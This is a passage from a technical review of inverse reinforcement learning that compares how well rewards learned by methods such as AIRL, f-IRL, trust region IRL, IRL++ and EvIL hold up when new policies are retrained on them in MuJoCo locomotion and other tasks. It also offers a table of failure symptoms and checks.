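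AIRL was the method that failed. On HalfCheetah, its joint policy reached 19% of the expert's return, but a new policy trained on its reward reached −3%. That is a return of about −370, close to the −311 that Diwan and colleagues measured for random actions on their version of the task. On the other three tasks, AIRL's joint policies had already failed, so there was no point in retraining. The HalfCheetah result is weaker evidence about retraining because the joint policy was itself poor. Still, the joint policy's return of 2,367 requires some forward running, and none of that ability carried over to the new policy.

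### Failure with a GAIL-style reward

Sapora and colleagues ran the test with far more data. They recorded 100 trajectories from an expert trained with PPO for 50 million steps. Their baseline was a GAIL-style method with two standard improvements, a gradient penalty to stabilise the discriminator and learning rates that decay during training. The discriminator took only states as input. They then trained new PPO policies on the final reward with five seeds and plotted the true return.

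On Ant the return was negative. The standard version of Ant gives a bonus of 1 for every step on which the robot stays healthy, so an ant that stood still for a whole episode would score about 1,000. A negative return means the ant lost more than its bonus by wasting torque or moving backwards. Random actions scored −108 in Fu and colleagues' experiments and 94 in Diwan and colleagues', so the new policies may have learned nothing useful.

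On Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, the new policies improved at first but stopped well short of the expert's level. Sapora and colleagues suspect that these policies were stuck in local optima and would never have converged. The plots compare the retrained policies with the expert rather than with the joint policies, so they show how far the retrained policies fall short of it but not how much of that shortfall existed before retraining.

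The same team then changed how they learned the reward, mainly by exposing the discriminators to a wider range of policies, and called the result IRL++. New PPO policies trained on its rewards did significantly better given enough training time, but they improved slowly on Walker2d and Ant. The team also added a shaping term optimised for fast learning, and called the combination EvIL. With EvIL, new policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on Ant they scored thousands of points more than with the baseline reward. Shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, so any improvement it brought must come from easier learning. Poor results in a retraining experiment may therefore be partly due to a reward that is reasonable but hard to learn from.

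### Joint and retrained scores over 20 seeds

Diwan and colleagues provide the most informative comparison because they report joint and retrained scores for several methods under the same conditions. They trained PPO experts to convergence, recorded 30 trajectories per task and tuned each method separately for each task.

New policies trained from scratch on AIRL's rewards scored only 18% of what the joint policies had scored on Hopper, 21% on HalfCheetah and 17% on Ant. With trust region IRL, the team's own method, the figures were 73%, 84% and 69%. These policies did much better, but still fell well short of the expert.

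Joint scores can be misleading, as they were on Hopper. AIRL's joint policy scored 0.68 and trust region IRL's scored 0.49, so anyone comparing the two methods in the usual way would choose AIRL. After retraining, however, trust region IRL scored 0.36 and AIRL scored 0.12.

Neither Hopper result is good, however. Converted back to raw returns, they are about 1,290 for trust region IRL and 450 for AIRL, compared with 3,532 for the expert. The constant-reward agent of Kostrikov and colleagues reached about 1,000. The policy trained on the better of the two rewards may therefore have learned little beyond staying upright. On HalfCheetah and Ant, trust region IRL's new policies returned about 3,440 and 3,430, which requires a good deal of running.

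AIRL's results also varied widely between seeds. Diwan and colleagues report that only a fraction of the baseline runs reached any meaningful performance. On HalfCheetah, the scores had a mean of 0.08 and a spread of 0.28, so some runs learned a partial gait while others apparently did worse than random. They think the likely causes are the new initial weights and rewards that are only locally valid. This agrees with the theory described earlier, but they didn't test it separately.

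The methods were also tested on Point Maze, where a point has to find its way around a wall. Trust region IRL fell from 1.03 to 0.98 and AIRL from 0.45 to 0.35. Gleave and colleagues saw a much sharper drop with AIRL on their version of this task. AIRL has now failed some version of this test in three separate studies, so a coding error in any one of them is an unlikely explanation.

For retraining, Diwan and colleagues used a variant of trust region IRL whose reward is a weighted sum of learned features. This variant imitates the expert less well than their main version. Its joint policies scored 0.49 on Hopper, 0.83 on HalfCheetah and 0.91 on Ant, compared with 0.81, 1.05 and 1.00 for the main version. They do not report retraining for the main version. Retraining on its reward might work better because the main version fits the expert more closely, or worse because a more flexible reward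 can be wrong in more ways in unfamiliar states.

Trust region IRL recovered the expert's policy exactly in a small grid world, where every quantity can be calculated without approximation. The shortfalls on the robots therefore probably come from the approximations that continuous tasks require, such as using a classifier to estimate the ratio of expert to learner visits.

NEAR, an earlier method by Diwan and others, learns its reward from the demonstrations before any policy training starts. Its only policy is trained from scratch on that reward, so there is no score from a jointly trained policy to compare it with. The reward is not learned by correcting a particular policy, although the method does adjust the reward's smoothness during policy training. NEAR scored only 0.22 on Hopper and 0.09 on HalfCheetah, which Diwan and colleagues attribute to its needing many more demonstrations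 than the 30 it had. Learning the reward independently of any policy removes one cause of failure, but the reward can still be inaccurate.

### Three newer methods, and whether their policies were new

Papers often present a high joint score as evidence of "reward recovery", so it is worth checking which policy earned each score.

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduces PIRO, which limits how far the reward can change in each update. Given one demonstration, it averaged 5,967 on Ant and 12,587 on HalfCheetah over five runs, compared with the expert's 5,926 and 12,266. These scores come from policies trained alongside the reward, not from scratch on the final reward. In each iteration, SAC continues training the previous policy on the current reward, and then the algorithm updates the reward. The only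 experiment that reuses a PIRO reward for control adds wind to LunarLander, a simulated landing task. PIRO's design gives some reason to expect that new policies trained on its rewards would also do well on the locomotion tasks, but there are no scores from retraining in the same environment to confirm this.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues ran f-IRL on the demonstrations from the original f-IRL study, keeping that study's settings except for standardised batch sizes and training lengths. The joint policies reached only 10% of the expert's return on Hopper, 4% on Walker2d, 0% on HalfCheetah and 17% on Ant, compared with 74% to 94% in the original study. The Ant return was 980, and GAIL and AIRL scored 997 and 991 in the same experiments. All three returns are about what an ant earns by standing still. The standardised settings may not suit f-IRL, since the closely related maximum-likelihood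 method of Zeng and colleagues did well in the same comparison. But f-IRL's near-expert retraining scores begin from joint policies whose returns another team could not reproduce under modestly different settings.

*BiCQL-ML* learns a reward and a Q-function from recorded data without training a separate policy, so every score comes from a SAC agent trained afterwards on the fixed reward. With one expert trajectory, these agents beat three imitation methods on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, HalfCheetah, they scored slightly below ValueDICE, which matches the expert's occupancy measure without a separate reinforcement learning stage. With ten trajectories, the agents reached near-optimal returns on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

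This would be strong support for retraining if the evidence were more precise. The paper shows learning curves but gives no numerical scores or ratios to an expert. The algorithm also learns from a larger set of recorded transitions that includes the demonstrations, so "one trajectory" doesn't mean the same thing here as it does for f-IRL. The paper says it used 42 random seeds, which is unusually many. Programmers often use 42 as the value of a single seed, so this may be a mistake, in which case the curves show one run per setting.

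The newest of the three papers is *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its method first trains a diffusion policy, which imitates the expert by gradually turning random noise into an action. It then derives a Q-function, a value function and a reward from that policy in sequence. No reinforcement learning agent trains alongside the reward, so an agent later trained on that reward would start from scratch unless it was initialized from the diffusion policy. The paper reports rewards as good as or better than those of leading methods, with training two to three times faster than the fastest alternative in most settings. Its tasks are mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand that turns a pen, and pushing a T-shaped block. None is a locomotion task, so these results cannot help settle the disagreement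 over Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant.

### Why the results disagree

The reward-learning method is the only explanation supported by controlled comparisons. Ni and colleagues compared f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL with AIRL, Sapora and colleagues compared IRL++ with a GAIL-style method, and Diwan and colleagues compared trust region IRL with AIRL. Each team kept the expert, the task and the retraining algorithm the same and found a large difference. These comparisons show that the method matters, but the methods in each pair differ in several ways, so it is unclear which difference is responsible.

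**Policy training between reward updates.** A policy trained from scratch on a learned reward should perform about as well as the original policy if the original was nearly soft-optimal for that reward when the reward stopped changing. The experiments fit this idea well. In Ni and colleagues' runs, f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL updated the reward once every ten episodes, or every 10,000 steps on HalfCheetah. AIRL updated it every 1,000 steps, so its policy had a tenth as much experience to adapt to each reward. Trust region IRL corrects each reward so that the current policy is optimal for it, at least in theory. IRL++ occasionally restarts the policy from random weights, so the policy has to learn the current reward from scratch.

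Still, this remains a conjecture, because AIRL also differed from f-IRL in its temperature and in the structure of its reward. Diwan and colleagues ran a version of their method without the reward correction, and it performed poorly, but they scored only its joint policies. None of these studies tested the conjecture directly by varying only the number of episodes between reward updates in f-IRL and retraining on each resulting reward.

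Retraining with SAC produced the highest scores, and retraining with PPO produced most of the poor ones. But AIRL's reward failed on HalfCheetah with both algorithms, scoring −0.03 with SAC and 0.08 with PPO. PPO also did much better on IRL++ rewards than on GAIL-style rewards for the same tasks, so using PPO is not enough to make retraining fail. The two teams that retrained with PPO had also trained their experts with it, so PPO can reach expert level on these tasks given the true reward and enough steps.

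PPO might still cope less well than SAC with a badly shaped reward. Testing this would require training both algorithms on the same frozen reward, which none of these studies did.

The entropy weight is a related possible cause. Diwan and colleagues found that it hardly affected their joint policies. On Ant, the scores stayed between 0.94 and 1.01 as the weight fell from 0.1 to 0.00001. This is reassuring about joint training, where the reward can keep adjusting to the policy, but it is little evidence about retraining, where the reward is fixed.

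Falls can't be the main explanation for the differences in score, because the methods also differ on HalfCheetah, where a fall doesn't end the episode. f-IRL scored 1.02 there, trust region IRL 0.70, and AIRL close to zero in both studies. Falls could explain some of the much wider gap on Hopper, where f-IRL scored 0.93 and trust region IRL 0.36. Diwan and colleagues corrected for survival bias with absorbing states, while Ni and colleagues describe no such correction. But Ni and colleagues' new Hopper agents returned about 3,340, more than three times what balancing alone earns, so survival bias cannot have produced most of that score. Retraining on one Hopper reward with and without absorbing states would show how much survival bias contributes.

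The evidence suggests that weaker experts are not easier to match. On HalfCheetah, the expert of Ni and colleagues returned 12,427 and the one used by Diwan and colleagues returned 5,050, and the retrained policies came closer to the stronger expert. On Hopper, the two experts were almost equal, at 3,593 and 3,532, but the retraining scores still differed by more than a factor of two. The teams used different versions of the simulator, so these returns are only roughly comparable, but it is hard to attribute such a large difference to the expert's level.

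Across these studies, more demonstrations did not lead to better scores. The best scores came from one trajectory and the worst from 100. The single trajectory was one of the expert's best, which may have made it a more consistent example. None of the studies retrained policies on rewards learned from different experts while keeping everything else the same.

Using three seeds rather than 20 makes an average noisier, but doesn't by itself push it upwards. The 2020 results also rest on at least 16 new policies, from three versions of f-IRL and one of maximum-entropy IRL on four tasks. If there was one run per version, the averages are too high for any f-IRL policy to have failed outright. If a fifth of retraining runs failed completely, the chance of 16 successes in a row would be about 3%. Luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, unless Ni and colleagues retrained only on rewards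 whose joint policies had already done well. That possibility matters more than the seed count, and the Ant result for maximum-entropy IRL gives some reason to take it seriously.

AIRL's poor results are not very puzzling. The theory predicts trouble when AIRL's training stops short of the optimum, and its rewards failed with both SAC and PPO. The gap between f-IRL and trust region IRL is harder to explain, because both methods should yield reusable rewards. On the three tasks they share, one scored between 0.82 and 1.02 and the other between 0.36 and 0.70.

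The most likely cause seems to be the restricted reward that Diwan and colleagues used for retraining, since it had already lowered the joint scores. Another possible cause is freezing only the fitted reward network, which differs slightly from the reward the joint policy trained on. Both explanations are guesses, but retraining on the main version of trust region IRL would test the first, and freezing the recent discriminators along with the fitted network would test the second. Running f-IRL with PPO, 20 seeds and a reward for absorbing states would show whether its scores stay near expert level under the stricter protocol.

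## Why a retrained policy falls short

When a retrained policy does badly, either the frozen reward ranks the bad behaviour above the expert's, or the new agent has failed to find the behaviour that the reward ranks highest. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that watching the policy act often does not show which of these happened. Comparing the policy's return with the expert's under the inferred reward usually identifies the cause.

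Suppose the expert's demonstrations of hopping earn 400 under the frozen reward. If a new policy that only shuffles earns 550, the reward is wrong because it ranks shuffling above hopping, and a better learning algorithm won't help. If the new policy earns 150, the agent has failed to find behaviour that earns at least 400. The reward could still have faults that a better agent would expose, but they don't yet explain the shortfall. If the agent trained with an entropy bonus, both returns should include it.

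Few studies report this comparison. Sapora and colleagues, for example, plot only the true return, so readers can't tell which problem produced the negative scores on Ant.

### Too little data from poor behaviour

A new agent performs poorly at first. By the end of reward learning, the joint policy is competent, and the latest updates to the reward network are based on that competent behaviour. The network may then be inaccurate in the states a new agent visits early in training.

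Adversarial IRL is especially vulnerable to this because the discriminator commonly trains on data from the latest policy alone. Sapora and colleagues warn that it can forget what it learned from earlier policies. For example, a discriminator that once gave a stumbling Hopper a low reward may no longer do so after hundreds of updates on data with no stumbles.

McKinney and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, although they inferred rewards from preference comparisons rather than demonstrations. Their method alternated between training the joint policy with SAC and collecting comparisons between pairs of 50-step clips of that policy. A simulated judge usually preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and the reward network learned to predict the judge's choices. The judge compared 2,000 pairs over 50 rounds. The robot was a version of HalfCheetah whose state includes its position,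 so the network had every input needed to compute the true reward.

The experiment varied how long the joint policy trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. The policy trained for 20,000 steps between rounds of comparisons in the shortest setting and 160,000 in the longest. Over 50 retraining runs per setting, training the joint policy longer improved it but made the retrained policies worse.

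The clips may explain why. In an example run with 8 million steps, most clips had a high true reward, while in a run with 1 million they covered the whole range from bad to good. A policy that trains for 160,000 steps between rounds probably runs well after the first few rounds, so most later comparisons are between good runs. The network then learns little about how bad running differs from mediocre running, which is what a new agent needs first. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. They did not test it directly, which would mean adding comparisons of poor clips to the 8-million-step data and retraining.

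The evidence for this effect from continuous control comes from one robot, and the effect did not appear in a small grid world where the agent walks from one corner to another. There, training the joint policy for longer left the retrained policies about as good as before, even though the EPIC distance between the inferred and true rewards began to grow after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the joint policy either finds the best policy for every reward, in which case a new agent does equally well, or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether.

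It also fits poorly with the IRL studies, where the methods that trained the policy for longer between reward updates gave better rewards. Longer training probably brings the policy closer to the optimum for the current reward, which should help retraining, but also leaves less data from poor behaviour, which should hurt it. Restarting the policy from random weights, as IRL++ occasionally does, is a way to get the first effect without the second. None of these studies measured the two effects separately.

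Michaud and colleagues tested a case that should have been much easier. They trained reward networks for two Atari games on an expert's play labelled with the true reward, so the networks did not have to infer the reward from behaviour. PPO agents trained on these networks for 10 million steps scored 142 on Breakout and 712 on Seaquest, about 40% of what agents trained on the true reward scored (360 and 1,746). The agents may have scored lower because the networks saw only expert play, but this is a guess without a comparison network trained on more varied play.

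In a retraining run, this problem should show up as an inferred return that levels off well below the expert's. The control run on the true reward is a good check because its saved checkpoints range from random to expert behaviour. The experimenter can score each one under the frozen reward. If the inferred return orders the good checkpoints correctly but is flat or jumbled among the poor ones, the reward lacks information about poor behaviour. Bad shaping alone would not cause this, because potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

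Another check is to continue training the joint policy on the frozen reward. If that policy stays good while agents trained from scratch fail, the reward works only near good behaviour.

### Spuriously high rewards in unfamiliar states

Missing data can also mislead an agent. A reward network assigns a reward to every state, including states absent from its training data, and it may give some of those unseen states higher rewards than any the expert receives.

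McKinney and colleagues built a 20-by-20 grid world to show this. A wall with a two-cell gap divides it into an inside room and an outside room. The true reward ranges from −1 to +10 and favours staying inside. A joint policy that learns the task spends nearly all its time inside, so the comparisons contain little information about the outside room.

In this experiment, McKinney and colleagues calculated the soft-optimal policy for the frozen reward instead of training a new agent by trial and error. They could do this because the world was so small. The calculation involved no learning algorithm, so a bad result had to come from the reward.

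With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the joint policies, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues then trained five networks on different random resamples of the comparisons and used their average as the reward. With this change, every new policy did at least as well as its joint policy, and the joint policies hardly changed.

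Averaging helps because it shrinks the largest error, which can determine where an optimal policy goes. Suppose the outside room has 200 cells with a true reward of zero, and a network's errors there are independent with a standard deviation of 5. The largest of the 200 errors will typically be about 14, more than the +10 available inside. The average of five such networks has a standard deviation of about 2.2 and a largest error of about 6, so staying inside is the best policy again.

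Real networks trained on similar data share some of their errors, and averaging cannot remove those. McKinney and colleagues tried ensembles only in the grid world, so it is unknown whether five networks would be enough for a robot with 11 or more state variables.

The problem is general. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough expected test error guarantees a low worst-case regret. But it also proves that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward can meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret. An experimenter therefore can't choose one error threshold and trust every reward that passes it. Similar problems persist when the training penalises the new policy for straying from a trusted one.

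A policy that exploits errors in the inferred reward gets a higher inferred return than the expert but a poor true return. When this happens, the experimenter can inspect the states where the new policy earns its highest inferred rewards. If several reward networks trained with different seeds disagree strongly about those states, the high rewards are probably spurious.

Testing the learned reward on hand-made inputs can reveal such errors before any retraining. Michaud and colleagues studied a grid world where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block, which appears in one of two corners. Their reward network was accurate on its training data, but it had only learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if not. They confirmed this by editing the images. The output was close to 1 with the goal removed and negative with many goals. For Hopper, an experimenter could test the reward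 on a robot lying on the floor, one standing still and one hopping at half speed.

A reward network can give strange outputs and still train a good policy. When Michaud and colleagues put a goal in both corners, the network's outputs changed completely, but PPO agents trained on them earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. A failed probe is therefore a good reason to run the retraining experiment, which is still needed to find out whether the strange outputs affect the policy.

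### Training for too long

Some reward errors do no harm until the agent is skilled enough to reach the states they affect. This leads to *over-optimisation*, where the new policy improves under the true reward for a while and then gets worse, even though its return under the inferred reward keeps rising.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, planted errors of this kind in three MuJoCo tasks. Their HalfCheetah earns a false bonus when its front tip is low and it is moving fast. Their Reacher earns 50 extra points once its arm has stayed in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. Random movement rarely triggers either bonus, but ordinary agents still learned to exploit them, which raised their observed return and hurt their true performance. These were hand-written errors in a known reward, so the experiment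 doesn't show how often IRL produces similar ones.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) provides an early example with learned rewards. The researchers froze reward networks from successful runs on nine games and trained new agents on them for 50 million steps. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained jointly with the reward network. The predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. During joint training, an annotator could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, and the researchers found persistent exploitation only when the feedback had stopped. Frozen rewards did not do significantly better than joint training in any of the nine games.

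In an example from IRL itself, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, inferred rewards from 3,186 recorded voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. Their map has 14,206 hexagonal cells, and at each step a ship stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell. An episode ends at the destination or after 512 steps. They froze each reward, trained new PPO agents on it for 12,800 episodes with three seeds, and measured how often the agents reached their destinations. An agent moving at random reaches its destination in 9% of episodes.

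Maximum-entropy IRL fitted one of the rewards as a weighted sum of 20 features, such as ice thickness, wind and distance to the destination. Agents trained on this reward reached the destination in at most 38.5% of episodes, and the rate later fell to 17.5%. They had learned to loiter in high-reward cells, because arriving ends the episode and they collect no more reward. This is the survival bias described earlier. If a good cell gives 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, a typical voyage of 78 moves earns about 5.4, while loitering until the time limit earns about 9.9.

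Vaidheeswaran and colleagues consider this consistent with reward hacking under optimisation pressure. That pressure exposed a fault that was probably in the reward from the start, since the example routes they calculated directly from the reward followed the right corridor but never ended at the destination. Early in training, some PPO agents may have reached the destination only because they hadn't yet learned to maximise the reward. Mismatched settings may also have contributed, since the IRL algorithm assumed a temperature of 1 and no discounting, while PPO used an entropy weight of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99.

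The effect of longer training can vary by task. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used preference comparisons to learn corrections to flawed hand-written rewards. They then trained new PPO policies on the corrected rewards to manage motorway traffic, set pandemic restrictions and dose insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. With about as many training steps as during the repair, the new policies were close to optimal on all three tasks. With many more steps, the traffic policies performed about as well as before, the pandemic policies improved and the insulin policies got worse.

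A likely reason is that the correction came from comparisons involving policies trained for a certain number of steps. Those comparisons did not include behaviour that emerges only with more training, so they did not correct the reward for it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend retraining for the same number of steps as the repair took. This is sensible for someone who needs a working insulin policy, but it's a bad way to test a reward because training stops before the reward's fault appears. The recommended number also applies only to the algorithm used during the repair. A more efficient algorithm might find the same exploit in far fewer steps.

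Over-optimisation can occur even while the true success rate rises. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an existing robot policy, rather than training one from scratch, to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from a frozen model that scored camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of episodes in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's success signal instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

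The reward model had looked accurate beforehand. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of the failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When the robot had instead opened the wrong drawer, the model scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely above chance. Luo and colleagues explain that an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. They therefore suggest scoring each type of outcome separately in the initial policy's episodes before training on the reward. A randomly initialised policy would seldom open even the wrong drawer, so for retraining from scratch this check needs episodes from partly trained policies.

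On a benchmark, plotting the true and inferred returns together makes over-optimisation easy to see. The curves separate when the policy starts to exploit the inferred reward. Without a true reward, someone has to watch the policy at several points in training, because an earlier policy may have been better than the final one.

### A sound reward that is slow to learn from

Sapora and colleagues explain that a reward can have the right optimal policies and still be badly shaped, and that IRL algorithms do nothing to prevent this. IRL compares the expert's return with the learner's. Shaping shifts both returns equally, so the difference between them is the same whether the reward is easy or hard to learn from. Ng and Russell asked in 2000 whether an IRL algorithm could be designed to find rewards that are easy to learn from.

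Without reward shaping, learning can take an enormous number of episodes. Suppose an agent has two options at each step and receives a reward only after making 20 correct choices in a row. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. With ideal shaping, it gets feedback after every choice and can learn each one separately.

Beginners' states also make it hard to find a good potential. Sapora and colleagues tried using the expert's value estimates as the potential. New agents learned faster on Ant, but this shaping hindered them on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. Their explanation is that the estimates are accurate only in the states an expert visits, so they can mislead an agent that is just starting.

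The scale of the reward can cause similar trouble. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also ran the original code of PEMIRL, a relative of AIRL that infers a separate context for each ship, and its rewards grew into the thousands in magnitude. New agents trained on these rewards reached their destinations in 35% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between seeds. With a shaping term, the average was 43%. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues conclude that the reward contains a usable signal but is badly scaled. With three seeds and a spread that wide, the increase from 35% to 43% could easily be chance.

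If the inferred return is still rising when training stops, and the reward ranks the control run's checkpoints correctly, the policy probably falls short because the reward is slow to learn from. More training steps, a fixed rescaling of the reward, or a different algorithm should then help. If the return has levelled off, more steps alone may not help, because the agent could be stuck in a local optimum.

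### A poor joint policy with a usable reward

A retrained policy can also perform far better than the joint policy. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues trained a more stable version of PEMIRL, and its joint policy reached the destination in only 4% of episodes, worse than moving at random. New agents trained on the frozen reward succeeded in 59%, even though they trained for 12,800 episodes and the joint policy for 32,000.

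The most likely explanation is that the joint policy was trained on a reward that kept changing, while the new agents had a fixed one. Another possible reason is that the discriminator still favoured expert-like moves, as it does when the joint policy is poor and easy to tell from the expert. This would also explain why a frozen GAIL discriminator did well here, with a 62% success rate, when GAIL-style rewards had failed on simulated robots. The best result, 81%, came from the state-only reward of standard AIRL.

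None of these agents matched the experts, whose recorded voyages all end at the destination. The new agents also took less direct routes than the real ships. Because the reward's inputs include the distance and direction to the destination, a reward that rises as the ship gets closer might produce much of the 59% without capturing how ships deal with ice.

A poor joint policy still usually suggests a bad reward, as it did for AIRL on HalfCheetah. But the reward may be good anyway, and an unnecessary retraining run is a much smaller loss than discarding a reward that works.

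### From symptom to cause

Several of these causes may affect the same reward. The control run on the true reward is a sensible first step, because the other symptoms are hard to interpret if that run also fails.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The control run on the true reward also falls short of the expert | Weak algorithm or too few steps | Fix the training set-up before judging the inferred reward |
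| The inferred return levels off below the expert's | Too little data from poor behaviour, or a local optimum | Score the control run's checkpoints under the frozen reward and see whether the poor ones are in the right order |
| New agents fail, but the joint policy stays good when it continues training on the frozen reward | A reward that works only near good behaviour | Compare inferred and true rewards on episodes from a random policy |
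| The inferred return passes the expert's while the true return stays low | Spuriously high rewards in unfamiliar states | Inspect the highest-reward states and compare several reward networks there |
| The true return rises and then falls while the inferred return keeps rising | Over-optimisation | Plot both returns, or watch the policy at several points in training |
| Success and one particular kind of failure rise together | A reward that confuses the two outcomes | Score each type of outcome separately |
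| Both returns are still rising when training stops | A sound reward that is slow to learn from | Train for longer, rescale the reward or change the algorithm |
| The agent ends episodes at once, or avoids ending them | Survival bias | Retrain on a constant reward, or use fixed-length episodes |
| The joint policy is poor but new agents do well | Unstable joint training | Keep the reward and repeat the retraining with more seeds |

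## Learning rewards that survive retraining

Most of the faults in the table above arise during reward learning, and several methods are designed to prevent them at that stage. IRL++ trains the reward on a wider range of policies. Trust region IRL and PIRO limit each update so that the final policy is close to the best one for the final reward. EvIL makes a sound reward faster to learn from, and BC-IRL adjusts the reward based on how it affects the policy.

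### IRL++ and the range of policies behind a reward

Sapora and colleagues kept the training loop of a GAIL-style method but changed which policies supply the discriminator's data.

An added buffer stores trajectories from every earlier policy, and the discriminator trains on the whole history. Because that history includes early stumbles, the reward still penalises stumbling at the end of training. The buffer also keeps the reward from going flat. Suppose three successive policies in the two-action task split their choices 50/50, 60/40 and 70/30. The last one matches the expert, so a discriminator trained on it alone can't tell the two apart. The three together pick A only 60% of the time, compared with the expert's 70%, so a discriminator trained on all of them still favours A. The buffer therefore preserves the direction of the reward, but it doesn't ensure the right size, which here is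 a gap of 0.85 between the two actions, the value at which 70/30 is optimal.

IRL++ also trains five policies and five discriminators side by side. Each discriminator gets data from one policy, and the reward is the average of all five discriminators. Averaging dilutes a high value that one network wrongly assigns to an unfamiliar state, as it did in the two-room grid world. Giving each discriminator its own policy makes them less likely to all share the same error.

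Finally, IRL++ occasionally replaces a policy with a randomly initialised one, with a probability that falls linearly during training. Early on, the discriminators therefore keep getting data from policies that have barely trained, as a retrained policy will have at first. Later, resets are rarer and the policies have time to match the expert. Sapora and colleagues describe this as moving gradually from a dual method to a primal one within a single run.

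To find out which parts mattered, they measured the correlation between the inferred and true rewards on Ant, over the states the learner visited:

| Version | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Without the buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| GAIL-style baseline | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Baseline plus the buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Baseline plus resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |

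Resets had the largest effect. Removing them from the full method cut its correlation from 0.67 to 0.25, and adding only resets to the five-learner baseline raised its correlation nearly to that of the full method. Five learners did better than one in every comparison. A larger reward network lowered the full method's correlation to 0.51, so the original network was not too small for the task.

This is good evidence that resets bring the inferred reward closer to the true one, but less direct evidence about retraining. Shaping also affects the correlation, and the comparison covers only visited states. The measurements also come from a single robot.

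The settings imply about 50 million simulator steps per learner, from 2,441 rounds with 2,048 parallel simulators taking 10 steps each. The expert trained for just as long. If each of the five learners collects its own data, the total is about 250 million steps. Resets don't add to this total, but the learners use some of these steps to relearn what they had already mastered.

### EvIL's evolved potential

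New policies trained on IRL++ rewards still improved slowly on Walker2d and Ant. EvIL therefore adds a second stage, which freezes the reward and searches for a shaping potential that makes it faster to learn from. The potential is a small neural network with weights $\theta$, and the search is an *evolution strategy*, which tries many random variations and moves towards the ones that work. Each generation has four steps:

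1. Draw 64 random noise vectors $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_{64}$ and add each, multiplied by a small number $\sigma$, to $\theta$. This gives 64 slightly different potentials.
2. For each potential, train a new policy from random weights on the frozen reward plus the shaping term. Record the policy's inferred return after every update.
3. Add up the recorded returns to get the area under the learning curve, $A_i$.
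4. Shift $\theta$ towards the noise vectors that gave large areas:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{64\,\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{64} A_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is here a learning rate.

The area is larger when a policy improves sooner. For example, if two policies each jump from a return of 0 to 100 and the experimenter records ten returns for each, the one that jumps by the third record has an area of 800, while the one that jumps by the ninth has an area of 200. The search cannot increase the area just by inflating the potential, because in this version of shaping the shaping terms sum to zero over an episode. The search uses only the area from each run, so it doesn't need the true reward or a gradient through the whole training run.

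The expert's value function can also serve as the potential. Sapora and colleagues consider this a strong baseline because an IRL algorithm would not normally have access to the expert's critic, the network that estimates future return. The evolved potential matched or beat the critic when policies trained on the true reward. On inferred rewards, the evolved potential sped up learning on all four robots, while the critic helped only on Ant.

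The critic's inaccuracy outside the expert's states may not fully explain this, because it should also cause trouble with the true reward, and shaping with the critic helped there. A mismatch in scale may be part of the answer. The critic predicts true returns, so if the inferred reward is ten times smaller than the true one, the shaping term can outweigh it. Rescaling the critic to match the inferred reward would be an easy way to test this.

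Evolving the potential takes a lot of compute, because the search trains 64 policies in each of 300 generations, or 19,200 in total. For Hopper and Walker2d, each policy trained for the first 20% of a normal run, so the search used as much training as 3,840 full runs. For Ant and Humanoid, policies in the last 100 generations trained for twice as long, which raises the total to 5,120. The paper's list of settings gives 600 generations rather than 300, which would make these totals higher.

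EvIL trains thousands of policies so that a later one can be trained more quickly. Sapora and colleagues concede that in the real world this would probably take more training than it saved, but they argue that many projects already have a reasonably accurate simulator. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, can infer a reward in simulation and then optimise it on the road. The extra practice in the simulator is cheap, and it reduces the expensive and dangerous practice needed in the real world.

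The reply is convincing when the final training takes a lot of resources, or when many agents will train on the same reward. It does not apply to someone who wants to retrain one Hopper in the simulator that produced the reward. It also depends on a potential evolved in one environment still helping in another, which Sapora and colleagues tested only between simulations. The search measures how quickly PPO learns early in a run, so the potential may help other algorithms less.

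### The reward correction in trust region IRL

Diwan and colleagues try to keep the policy always soft-optimal for the current reward, as dual methods guarantee, without solving a full reinforcement learning problem after every reward update. Their method changes the policy by only a small step, then works out which reward the new policy is optimal for.

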